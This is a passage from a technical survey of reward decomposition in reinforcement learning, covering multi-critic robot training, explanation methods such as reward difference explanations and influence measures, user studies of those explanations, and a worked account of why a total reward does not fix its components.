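The bottom row's total is lower than either critic's total. This error is the reverse of HRA's, since a sum of minima cannot exceed the minimum of the sums. SAC-D instead finds the critic with the lower total and uses all of that critic's component values, here 5 and −3.

The second change is meant to reduce interference between heads that share layers. An ordinary update follows the average of the components' gradients, the directions that would reduce each head's error fastest. A head with a very large error can dominate this average and make the other heads worse. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) instead uses the direction near the average that most helps the component that would otherwise benefit least. In practice, it gave less weight to heads with large errors.

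MacGlashan and colleagues compared the methods on eight simulated tasks with between two and nine components, including Lunar Lander and several walking robots. They trained each method ten times per task, using SAC settings published by other researchers. Across all tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, though its scores varied more. The plain template scored significantly lower. On a two-legged robot that has to cross obstacles, SAC-D with CAGrad clearly beat SAC, possibly because learning several predictions improved the shared layers.

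Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, was the exception where CAGrad mattered. Without it, SAC-D did much worse than SAC. Episodes in Ant rarely end in failure, so the critic is trained on few examples of it, and each one causes a large error because all future progress, control costs and survival rewards suddenly stop. An ordinary critic has a smaller error because it predicts only the total, in which positive and negative components partly cancel out. When the researchers removed these early endings from the task, SAC-D performed much more like SAC.

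The improvement came with slower training. On the obstacle task, SAC made 174 training steps per second, SAC-D made 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad made 26. The benchmark measures how well the agents performed, so it does not establish how accurate each head was.

### Several critics for one robot

Robotics researchers often divide rewards into a few groups, such as "walking" and "arm control", and train a critic for each. Many of these systems train the actor with PPO, which makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. With several critics, each action has an advantage for every group, and the designer has to decide how to combine them.

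Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, train a four-legged robot with an arm. They use one critic for locomotion, one for manipulation and one for the timing of the robot's steps. Before adding the three advantages together, they normalise each one by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ over a batch of experience. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PUMA*, train a four-legged robot to do parkour, and they form the weighted sum first and normalise only the result:

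```
Normalise each group:   Σ_i (A_i − μ_i) / σ_i
Normalise the sum:      (Σ_i w_i A_i − μ) / σ
```

Whether the advantages are summed before or after they are normalised can change whether PPO makes an action more or less likely. Suppose the "task" advantages in a batch have a standard deviation of 8 and the "smoothness" advantages have one of 0.5, with both means at zero and both weights at 1. A quick lunge has a task advantage of +4 and a smoothness advantage of −1. Summing first gives +3, which stays positive when divided by the standard deviation of the sums, so PPO makes the lunge more likely. Normalising each component first gives 4/8 − 1/0.5 = −1.5, so PPO makes it less likely.

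With normalisation by group, the effective weight of each group is 1/σ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of the group's advantages. If a designer multiplies all the rewards in one group by 10, its advantages and their standard deviation both grow tenfold, and the change cancels out. Consistent with this, when Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues multiplied the locomotion or manipulation rewards by 5 and by 10, the robot with several critics behaved much as before. With a single critic, it learned only whichever skill had the larger rewards.

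They present this robustness as an advantage, and it does save a lot of tuning, but the agent no longer optimises the designer's weighted sum. The effective weights depend on how much each group's advantages vary, and they shift as the policy changes. When a group's rewards become nearly constant, its σ shrinks and its remaining fluctuations count for more. Leaving aside some details of PPO, training can settle only at a policy that small changes cannot improve under the current weights 1/σ_i, which may be far from the weights the designer chose.

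Weights within a group keep their ratios, but a large weight on one component can reduce the influence of the rest of the group relative to other groups. The locomotion group for this robot includes a penalty with weight −400 for ending an episode early and rewards with weight 2 for moving at the commanded speed. A batch with many falls will have a large σ for locomotion, which reduces the influence of speed tracking relative to arm control. The −400 therefore isn't a measure of how bad a fall is compared with a badly placed arm.

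Each critic can still accurately estimate its group's value under the robot's actual policy, and these values add up to the value of the named total. However, the robot does not choose its actions to maximise that total, so a person who compares the raw component values may misjudge which component determined an action.

Separate critics can help without this kind of normalisation. Wang and colleagues give weights of 3, 1.5 and 1 to their reward groups for speed tracking, foot placement and regularisation (penalties for jerky or wasteful movement), and their method preserves the ratios between these weights. Replacing the separate critics with a single critic reduced the success rate from 96.2% to 45.7% on the steepest version of a course where the robot kicks off a sloping wall to cross a gap, and from 94.7% to 19.9% on the steepest version of a climbing course. The effect was small on easier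 terrain such as stepping stones, where the success rate fell from 98.7% to 96.8%.

Designers can also change the weights deliberately during training. In *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL*, Tolomei, Mittal and colleagues (2026) teach a four-legged robot with an arm to push and pull chairs. An exploration component rewards the robot for reaching towards useful contact points, and without it the robot never learned to make contact. During training, the exploration weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the regularisation weight rises from 0.15 to 0.24, and the task weight stays at 0.75. They apply these weights directly to the advantages and describe no normalisation by group.

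The robot moved the chair to its goal in 94.1% of attempts in simulation, averaged over five training runs, and in 40 of 58 attempts on real furniture. With fixed weights, it relied too heavily on contact and tipped the chair over more often. The weights change during training, so adding up the component values correctly requires the weights from the right stage.

*APEX* (Sood, Nakhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses one critic for an animal-like "style" of movement and another for the task. The paper reports that its method tolerates up to 30-fold changes in the scale of the reward weights. Part of this tolerance may come from the method's use of recorded movements to guide the robot's joints early in training. Whatever the cause, a weight that can change this much with little effect on behaviour is weak evidence of the robot's priorities.

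### One critic or two

The advantage of separate critics is hard to measure, because researchers often change other parts of the system at the same time. *Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) compares one critic with two on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that has to reach for targets while standing or walking. The first evaluation strongly favoured two critics, but it held the robot's fingers open. The policy trained with one critic had controlled the fingers for most of its training, so Yardımcı tested it again with that control restored.

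| | Two critics | One critic, fingers held open | One critic, controlling its fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing: steps to reach a target | 6.5 | 22.6 | 8.3 |
| Standing: valid reaches per 1,000 steps | 14.3 | 7.0 | 12.7 |
| Standing: valid reach rate | 65.2% | 53.8% | 59.4% |
| Walking: steps to reach a target | 7.0 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| Walking: valid reaches per 1,000 steps | 13.7 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
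| Walking: valid reach rate | 63.1% | 51.1% | 62.5% |

When the robots stood, the two-critic robot's lead in speed fell from 3.5 times to 1.3 times, and its lead in valid reaches fell from 2 times to 1.1 times. When they walked, the two robots had almost the same number of valid reaches.

Even the remaining gap may be unrelated to the number of critics. Yardımcı trained each design only once, without fixing the random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the results vary by chance. The two runs also used different reward weights and training exercises. In the evaluation, the one-critic arm policy was paired with a walking policy it had not trained with.

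The runs also used the advantages differently. Both robots had separate actors for the legs and the arm. The one-critic run trained both actors on a single combined advantage. The two-critic run normalised the two advantages separately and trained each actor only on its own advantage. The arm actor in that run therefore received no locomotion penalty when an arm movement upset the robot's balance, and neither actor was trained on the total reward. To isolate the effect of the critics, Yardımcı proposes changing only the critic, with at least three random seeds.

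## Explaining a decision by its component values

An agent chooses the action with the highest total value, so explaining its choice requires comparing that action with the alternatives. The size of a component value doesn't reliably show how much the component affected the choice, because a component can be large for every action and make no difference. The main methods therefore measure how the component values differ between actions.

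### Reward differences

To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the component values one by one. They call the result a reward difference explanation (RDX):

Δ_k(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_k(s,a₁) − Q_k(s,a₂)

A positive Δ_k is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. An RDX is usually a bar chart with one bar per component, and the bars add up to the difference between the two totals. For example, a lander close to the ground might have these values:

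| Component | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| velocity | 18 | 12 | +6 |
| crash | −4 | −9 | +5 |
| angle | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| main | −9 | −8 | −1 |
| position | 13 | 20 | −7 |
| Total | 23 | 19 | +4 |

The agent fires the engine, although the largest single difference, for position, favours doing nothing. With a dozen components a chart like this becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the reasons that settle the matter. It consists of a set of positive reasons, MSX⁺, and a set of negative ones, MSX⁻:

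```
d    = Σ |Δ_k| over all components with Δ_k < 0
MSX⁺ = the smallest set of components with Σ Δ_k > d
v    = (Σ Δ_k over MSX⁺) − (the smallest Δ_k in MSX⁺)
MSX⁻ = the smallest set of components with Σ (−Δ_k) > v
```

In the example, the reasons against firing the engine add up to d = 7 + 1 = 8. Velocity contributes only 6, but velocity and crash together contribute 11, so they form MSX⁺. Removing crash, the smaller of the two, leaves v = 6. Position alone outweighs this with 7, so it forms MSX⁻. The explanation is that the agent fires the engine because of velocity and crash, despite position, and that both are needed to outweigh position.

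A program can find MSX⁺ by adding positive reasons, largest first, until their total exceeds d. Sometimes every reason is necessary, so the MSX is as long as the RDX. If a₁ is better on every component, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, although their strict inequality would require one positive reason.

An RDX can correctly explain why an agent chose an action but still mispredict the rewards that follow. For the HRA lander that crashed to avoid further penalties, the bars correctly showed why it preferred doing nothing. They did not forecast the rewards it would receive, because each component's value assumed that the lander would go on to maximize that component alone.

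Single motor commands can also be too small to explain. If several objects lie to the left of a robot's gripper, "move left" could be the start of a move towards any of them. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating a whole grasp as one action. The robot arm has to pick up cubes in a set order of colours, and its reward has one component for colour and one for shape. In one scene, the robot chose a blue cube (colour 0.557, shape 0.516) over a red one (colour 0.017, shape 0.745). The blue cube's value was 0.540 higher for colour and only 0.229 lower for shape, so colour determined the choice.

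Lu and colleagues gave such numbers to a language model, which answered users' questions about them. Their published prompt contains arithmetic errors. For example, it lists the shape difference between the chosen cube and another blue cube as −0.09, but subtracting the values gives +0.09. With the wrong sign, the rejected cube appears better on both components. A program could catch this kind of error by checking that the differences add up to the difference between the totals, here 0.07.

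A component value also hides when the reward will arrive. At γ = 0.99, a "crash" value of −37 could mean a 37% chance of crashing immediately or a certain crash 100 steps from now. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, therefore split each component value again, by time step:

Q^π(s,a) = Σ_h γʰ Σ_k R_{h,k}(s,a)

Here R_{h,k} is the reward expected from component k exactly h steps ahead. The predictions have to stop at some horizon H. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, the value they omit is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) in absolute value. At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this bound is about 37, compared with a maximum possible value of 100, so an agent that plans far ahead needs a long series of predictions.

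### Influence

For continuous actions, which an RDX cannot compare one by one, MacGlashan and colleagues measure how far the agent's preferred action would move if one component disappeared. Ideally, they would train one optimal agent with component i and another without it, and take the distance between the two agents' actions in state s. To avoid the cost of retraining, they keep the component values of the current policy and leave component i out of the sum:

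```
Q_¬i(s,a) = Σ_{j≠i} w_j Q_j(s,a)

shift     = ‖ argmax_a Q(s,a) − argmax_a Q_¬i(s,a) ‖
```

Suppose a walking robot chooses a throttle setting a between 0 and 1. Its reward has an "alive" component that rewards staying upright, a "forward" component that rewards progress and an "energy" component that penalizes effort, each with weight 1. The total is 500 + 12a − 10a², which is highest at a = 0.6.

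| Component | Value at throttle a | Value at 0.6 | Best throttle without it | Shift | Slope at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alive | 500 | 500 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| forward | 12a | 7.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 12 |
| energy | −10a² | −3.6 | 1 | 0.4 | −12 |

"Alive" accounts for 99% of the total value but doesn't affect the choice of throttle, because its expected value is 500 whatever the robot does. A bar chart of the values at a = 0.6 would show one large bar for "alive" and two tiny ones for the components that determine the action.

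Finding the best action again for every component is still slow, so the working version of the measure considers one small step uphill from the agent's current action ā, with step size λ:

I_i(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s,ā) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s,ā)‖

The two totals differ only by the weighted component i, so this simplifies to λ|w_i| · ‖∇_a Q_i(s,ā)‖, the weighted steepness of that component at the current action. It measures how strongly the component pulls on the action, not how far the action would move without it. Two components that exactly balance each other at the agent's action therefore always get equal values. In the example, "forward" and "energy" each get half of the total influence, although removing them would shift the throttle by different amounts.

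Zero influence also does not mean that a designer can safely remove a component. The remaining values still depend on the agent following its current policy after this action. If a designer removed "alive" and retrained the robot, it might learn a different policy, such as sprinting and then falling over.

MacGlashan and colleagues applied the measure to a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The "forward" component had the most influence for most of the run, but "failure", the penalty for falling, had more when the robot was about to fall into a pit. "Failure" also had the most influence when the robot got stuck at an obstacle, where it stood still rather than risk a fall. They suggest that more exploration might help if the obstacle is passable.

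In Lunar Lander, averaged over ten training runs, the "crash" component began with a large share of the influence, which shrank as the agent learned. The "landing" component had little influence early on. The shaping components for position, velocity and angle kept a large share throughout, which the researchers saw as a possible sign that the agent relied on them too much.

### Finding faults in training

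Component values can also reveal faults that a total would hide. In one Lunar Lander agent, MacGlashan and colleagues compared each head's predictions with the rewards that followed. Most matched well, but the "landing" prediction stayed flat at the end of the episode when it should have risen. At γ = 0.99, the correct value climbs from about 79 to 100 over the last 25 steps before the bonus.

The cause was missing information in the state. After touchdown, the simulator waits many steps before it gives the landing bonus, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait, so the network could not tell the first step of the wait from the last. The researchers added a timer that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. They trained two new predictors on 2,000 recorded flights, one with the timer and one without, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings.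 The timer cut the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true values from 0.521 to 0.996. This experiment tested only the predictions, so it does not show that the timer would make the agent land better.

The "crash" head had a different problem. A crash only ever costs points, so its value cannot be above zero, but once the agent had learned to land, the predictions drifted back and forth across zero. MacGlashan and colleagues fixed this by capping the training target:

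y_crash = min(0, r_crash + γQ_crash(s′,a′))

Training also included a small penalty for any positive prediction. The constraints kept the predictions negative and did not change how well the agent learned to fly. The fault was worst when the agent trained on a store of only 20,000 recent steps instead of the usual million, and the published comparison uses that setting.

Juozapaitis and colleagues had found much larger positive values in HRA's penalty heads. They traced these to Adam, a standard optimiser, whose adaptive step sizes can push a prediction slightly above zero early in training. Because each head's target includes its own prediction for the next state, the error can then grow. But a sign constraint catches only impossible values. A "crash" head that predicts −5 when the correct value is −50 would satisfy it, and it can't be applied to components such as "velocity", which can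 be positive or negative.

The third case is the walker from the first section, which stood still until the researchers lowered the early weight on "failure". An untrained robot falls over far more often than it moves forward, so it learns about "failure" long before it learns about "forward". With a constant weight, "forward" became more influential than "failure" only as the robot improved. When the researchers started with a lower weight and restored the full penalty over about a million training steps, "forward" had the most influence from early on. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that component values can explain behaviour, because the researchers changed the component they suspected and the behaviour changed as they expected. The weight schedule mainly sped up learning, since the robot eventually learned to walk without it.

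### What people learn from the bars

Those examples come from experts examining their own agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested 124 people with no training in AI, mostly students, on a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. Participants first predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group saw only this, a second also saw bars for six reward components, a third also saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

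People who saw both bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.005), but neither kind alone gave a significant improvement. Pooling the groups showed a significant benefit from bars and a weaker one from saliency maps (p = 0.086).

The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move. Accuracy varied widely between decision points and did not improve with practice in any group. At several points, participants given both explanations did worst and those given none did best. Some people given both tried to consider everything they had seen, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

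The bars did help some participants notice a fault. The agent's heads predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forces, even for actions that attacked an enemy. The agent had learned with Sarsa, so its values included the random attacks it made while exploring, as in the cliff example of the previous section. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, pointed out this "paranoia".

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two online studies, one with 127 participants for a driving game and one with 159 for Pacman. Participants had to work out an agent's priorities, for example whether it gave more priority to speed or to keeping to the right-hand lane. Two groups saw still images with bars showing the component values, and two saw short videos without the bars. In each pair, one group saw moments that an algorithm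 had picked as important and the other saw randomly sampled moments.

In both games, people who saw the bars judged the agents' priorities more accurately (p < 0.02 for each comparison in the driving game). Selecting important moments to show helped only in Pacman. People who saw the bars were no more confident or satisfied than those who watched the videos, so their own impressions were a poor measure of how much they had understood.

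The driving study is the stronger of the two. Its correct answers came from the reward settings, such as 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. In the Pacman study, the researchers inferred each agent's priorities from its actions and Q-values, then showed participants bars of those same Q-values. The Pacman bars also covered only the chosen action, so participants could see how large each component was but not whether it affected the choice. Both studies used HRA, so their bars showed own-policy values. The driving game had no bar for the crash penalty, so a driver that changed lanes to avoid a collision would have appeared to do so for other reasons.

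Bars showing component values may work better when people can also see what the alternative actions lead to. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show the agent's car for seven steps after its chosen action, alongside a second car that starts with the agent's second-best action. In two studies, participants who saw both the paths and the bars were better at judging the agent's preferences than those who saw either alone. The paths could also help people detect misleading bars, because they show what the agent does next.

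A more recent comparison suggests that predicted rewards are hard to interpret without names. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

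| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Expected reward for each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The expected-reward explanation split the total by time step rather than by component. People used it to identify the "lose a life" agent correctly 50.5% of the time, probably because that was the only agent that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, they averaged about 30%. A bar labelled "dots" would presumably have made the task much easier, but participants would then have been relying on the label.

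### Language models that name the parts

*TalkToAgent* (2025) automates the whole process, from splitting the reward to explaining the result. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as what the agent is trying to achieve in the long run, and a language model selects a suitable explanation method. For questions about expected rewards, a second model rewrites the reward function's code to return each component separately and names the components. The system then simulates the future from the current state and records each component's reward at every step. Another model describes a chart of these rewards in words. Using a simulation instead of learned heads avoids the problem of one head picking up another's information, but the result depends on an accurate simulator.

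The demonstration task is to control two pumps that feed four connected water tanks. The reward penalises errors in the water levels h₁ and h₂ of the two lower tanks, and changes in the pump settings u between one step and the next:

r_t = −[100(error in h₁)² + 100(error in h₂)² + ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖²]

When asked about one moment, the system answered that the agent was prioritising h₂ and would sacrifice some "control effort" to correct it quickly. The paper also calls the third term "control effort", but its formula penalises changes in the pump settings. A pump that runs constantly at full power therefore has a penalty of zero. An operator who took the name literally could conclude that the agent was saving energy when it was only avoiding sudden adjustments.

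With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right explanation method for about 97% of 90 test questions. The paper reports no accuracy figure for the split of the reward or for the component names. One of the language models checks generated code, but its published instructions cover only alternative control policies. Checking that the components sum to the original reward would catch arithmetic errors but not misleading names.

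All these methods assume that the labels are accurate, and none of the user studies tested what happens when one is wrong. If the labels "velocity" and "position" were swapped in the lander example, the total difference would still be +4 and the agent would still fire its engine. But the explanation would be that it fired to get closer to the pad, when position was the main reason against firing. A designer who wrote the reward code would notice such a swap. It is much harder to notice when part of one component's reward has moved into another, because the bars change but the total and the agent's behaviour stay the same.

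## Why a total reward does not determine its components

Suppose someone knows the total reward for every state and action and wants to split it into K components. They can choose K − 1 of the components however they like, because the last one can always make up the difference:

R_K(s,a) = R(s,a) − R_1(s,a) − … − R_{K−1}(s,a)

If a reward is the sum of K component functions, the total leaves K − 1 of them free. For the nine-part Lunar Lander reward, this leaves eight free numbers for each combination of state and action. More data on the total would not narrow the choice, since every possible split adds up to the same total at every step.

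A transfer between components adds a function g to one component and subtracts it from another:

```
R_1′(s,a) = R_1(s,a) + g(s,a)
R_2′(s,a) = R_2(s,a) − g(s,a)
```

When all weights are 1, adding a function g to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged, however g depends on the state and action. With K components, at most K − 1 such transfers turn any split of the total into any other. For each component except the last, one transfer adds the difference between its new and old versions and subtracts that difference from component K. Component K then also has its new value, because both splits have the same total.

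### Trivial decompositions

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, note that every task has an "endless array" of decompositions, most of them uninteresting. For example, each component can receive an equal share of the total, or one component can receive the whole total and the rest zero. Lin and colleagues list two more for Monster-Treasure. In one, the first component is the total plus an arbitrary function f of the agent's position, and the second is −f. The other moves half of the treasure reward into the monster component.

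In the table, t is the treasure reward and m is the monster reward. The last column shows the two components when the agent reaches the treasure and touches the monster in the same step, so t = 2 and m = −2.

| Split | Component 1 | Component 2 | Transfer g | Treasure and monster together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | t | m | 0 | +2 and −2 |
| Equal shares | (t + m)/2 | (t + m)/2 | (m − t)/2 | 0 and 0 |
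| All in one | t + m | 0 | m | 0 and 0 |
| Arbitrary f | t + m + f | −f | m + f | f and −f |
| Half the treasure moved | t/2 | m + t/2 | −t/2 | +1 and −1 |

The total is 0 in every row. Under the intended split, the agent has gained a treasure but also had a collision. With equal shares, every component is 0, so the step looks the same as one on an empty square. If f is 50 at that position, the agent appears to face a trade-off 25 times as large as the real one.

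The split with f is the most likely to mislead, because its second component depends only on where the agent is. A person who examined that component might find a pattern, such as higher values on the left side of the grid, and name the component "stay left", even though the actual reward contains no such preference.

Trivial splits also occur in practice. Grimm and Singh trained a network to divide the reward in a small grid with a prize in each corner, and one run put all four prizes into a single component even though the training objective discouraged this. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, add a training term to avoid equal shares and all-in-one splits. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a network that has to find its own components needs explicit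 incentives to avoid the all-in-one split. Such incentives favor some splits over others, although all of them fit the total equally well.

Other alternatives are perfectly sensible. *TalkToAgent* instructs a language model to "correctly decompose" a reward function, but its water-tank reward has at least two reasonable decompositions. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two water levels, the penalty for them is

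100e₁² + 100e₂² = 50(e₁ + e₂)² + 50(e₁ − e₂)².

The left-hand side has one component per tank, while the right-hand side has one for the overall water level and one for the imbalance between the tanks. When one tank is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the left-hand side gives each tank a penalty of 1, while the right-hand side gives a penalty of 0 for the overall level and 2 for the imbalance. An operator might find either split useful, and the formula does not determine which to use.

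### Potential-based shaping

Some transfers change the component values without changing any comparison between actions. They have the same form as potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed in 1999 as a safe way to give an agent extra reward for progress. Wiewiora (2003) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that they were trying to prevent arbitrary extra rewards from distracting an agent from its task. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for approaching a goal and loses nothing for retreating could collect the bonus forever by walking back and forth.

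Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, but the agent has to pay it back when it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it. The reason is that the discounted extra rewards cancel out along any path:

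```
  [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
= −Φ(s₀)
```

If Φ is bounded, γ is below 1 and every terminal state has a potential of 0, the discounted sum of the extra reward depends only on the starting state. The extra reward therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every policy, optimal or not.

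It follows that if g has this form, the transfer changes the component values to

```
Q_1′(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) − Φ(s)
Q_2′(s,a) = Q_2(s,a) + Φ(s)
```

An RDX compares two actions in the same state, so Φ(s) drops out and every bar stays the same.

No other transfers have this property. If a transfer leaves every comparison unchanged, the value of g itself must be the same for all actions in a state. Call this value −Φ(s). A reward equals its value now minus the discounted value expected at the next step, so

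g(s,a) = −Φ(s) + γE[Φ(s′)],

which is the potential-based form, averaged over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a single reward function. In a task with four actions, a general transfer has four free numbers per state, and one that preserves every chart has only one.

The same freedom limits inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result from econometrics by Magnac and Thesmar. If the expert chooses somewhat randomly, with better actions more likely, then the expert's choice probabilities determine the reward up to a potential, given the discount factor and the way the environment responds to actions. An observer who never sees a reward is therefore missing only one function of the state, while someone who knows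 the total exactly but not its components is missing K − 1 functions of the state and action.

A component whose bar in an RDX is zero can still affect training. If it consists entirely of potential-based shaping, its value is −Φ(s) for every action, so its bar is always zero. Yet Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning with values stored in a table, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on learning as raising the initial Q-values by Φ(s). The shaping may therefore help the agent learn faster, which comparing the component's accurate values would not reveal.

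In Lunar Lander, by contrast, the shaping components dominated Juozapaitis and colleagues' explanations. This could happen because the task's shaping is not exactly potential-based. The task rewards the change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) without the factor γ, while the agents used γ = 0.99. The last step of an episode also has no shaping reward, so the agent's remaining potential is never subtracted. With exact potential-based shaping and accurate values, the shaping bars in the explanations would have been zero.

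### Transfers that change or reverse the bars

In the previous section, firing the main engine had a higher value for the lander than doing nothing, 23 to 19. The next table shows the lander's velocity and position values under three splits of the same total reward. The second split moves a potential-based function with Φ(s) = 30 from velocity to position. The third moves 9 points from velocity to position only when the lander fires its main engine in this state, which it never revisits.

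| Split | Velocity: fire | Velocity: nothing | Difference | Position: fire | Position: nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 12 | +6 | 13 | 20 | −7 |
| Potential-based transfer | 48 | 42 | +6 | −17 | −10 | −7 |
| 9 points for firing | 9 | 12 | −3 | 22 | 20 | +2 |

In every row, the velocity and position components sum to 31 for firing and 32 for doing nothing. The other components also stay the same, so the lander still fires.

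The potential-based transfer preserves the differences but not the values. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, some researchers simply display the component values. After the transfer, such a display would show position as an expected loss instead of a substantial expected gain, even though the decision would be the same.

The 9-point transfer reverses both bars, and velocity goes from the largest reason for firing to the largest reason against it. The minimal sufficient explanation changes from "the lander fires because of velocity and crash, despite position" to "the lander fires because of crash, despite velocity."

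In fact, a suitable transfer can produce any set of bars that adds up to the right total. Choose any component values Q_k′ that sum to the agent's total Q-value, and define the rewards as

R_k′(s,a) = Q_k′(s,a) − γE[Q_k′(s′,a′)].

These rewards sum to the original total, and their values under the agent's policy are the chosen ones. Lin and colleagues (2019) use a similar rearrangement to display the rewards implied by their network's predicted returns. They call those rewards arbitrary because their method has access only to the total. Checking that the bars add up correctly would catch arithmetic errors, but it would not rule out any of these charts, since the bars in each one do add up.

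### Does it matter if the behaviour is the same?

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the components are for, even though the agent behaves the same way under every split. Skalse and colleagues address the analogous question about whole reward functions. They treat ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result.

The objection is mostly right for control, because an agent that maximises the total has the same optimal policies however the total is split. In practice, very large transfers between components could still make them harder to learn. If two heads predict values of about +1,000 and −1,000, errors of 1% in each could add up to 20, ten times the value of a treasure worth 2.

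The objection fails for HRA, which trains each component as if it were the only reward. In the two-prize task, an HRA agent with one component per prize waits forever, because waiting appears to be worth 18. If one component holds the whole reward, waiting is worth 9 and a prize is worth 10, so the agent takes a prize. It also takes a prize if the reward is divided equally between the components. These two splits are useless as explanations, but they produce better behaviour than the meaningful split by prize. Splits can also affect the behaviour of robots whose training normalises each reward group separately, because moving reward between groups can change how much each group's advantages vary.

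People read the bars to learn something that the agent's behaviour alone does not show, so the objection does not hold for explanation. Writing the components in code is better than inferring them from a total, because the code specifies the reward that each head should learn. But the designer of the water-tank controller could have written the same penalty in terms of overall level and imbalance, and an agent trained only on the total would have learned exactly the same way. The bars show how the agent's expected reward divides under one set of components, and readers need to know which set that is.

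Reweighting components can change the agent's behaviour in ways that depend on the split. After a transfer, the weighted total is

w_1(R_1 + g) + w_2(R_2 − g) = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + (w_1 − w_2)g.

The function g cancels out only when the two weights are equal. In the route example from the first section, the agent chose the long, safe route over the short, risky one. Suppose a designer wants a bolder agent and cuts the weight on the second component, labelled "monster", to a tenth.

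| Split | New total reward | Short route | Long route | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | t + 0.1m | 1.58 | 1.31 | short |
| Half the treasure moved | 0.55t + 0.1m | 0.85 | 0.72 | short |
| Equal shares | 0.55t + 0.55m | 0.64 | 0.72 | long |
| All in one | t + m | 1.17 | 1.31 | long |

With equal shares or the all-in-one split, the agent is as cautious as before. With the arbitrary function f, the new total is t + m + 0.9f, and the agent may start seeking places where f is high. If g is potential-based, then (w_1 − w_2)g is too, so adding it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

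Starting with a low weight on "failure" helped MacGlashan and colleagues' walking robot, but its effect also depended on how the reward was split into components. If half of the penalty for falling had been in the "forward" component, the same weight would have left about half of the penalty in place.

Reusing a component in another task is riskier still, because the other components no longer cancel g. An agent trained on the "treasure" component alone would maximise t + g. If g is potential-based, the agent still learns to seek treasure, even in an environment that responds differently to its actions, as long as the component calculates g from the actual next state.

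A component that depends only on the current state and action cannot adjust to a new environment, because it contains an average over the next states of the original one. Suppose γ = 0.9 and moving left used to lead to a state with a potential of 10, while moving right led to one with a potential of 0. The component then includes a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for moving left, which a discounted penalty of 9 at the next step used to cancel. If the new environment swaps the two directions, an agent that moves left gets the bonus without the penalty, and one that moves right gets the penalty without the bonus. Moving left therefore appears to be worth 18 points more than moving right, and none of that difference comes from the treasure.

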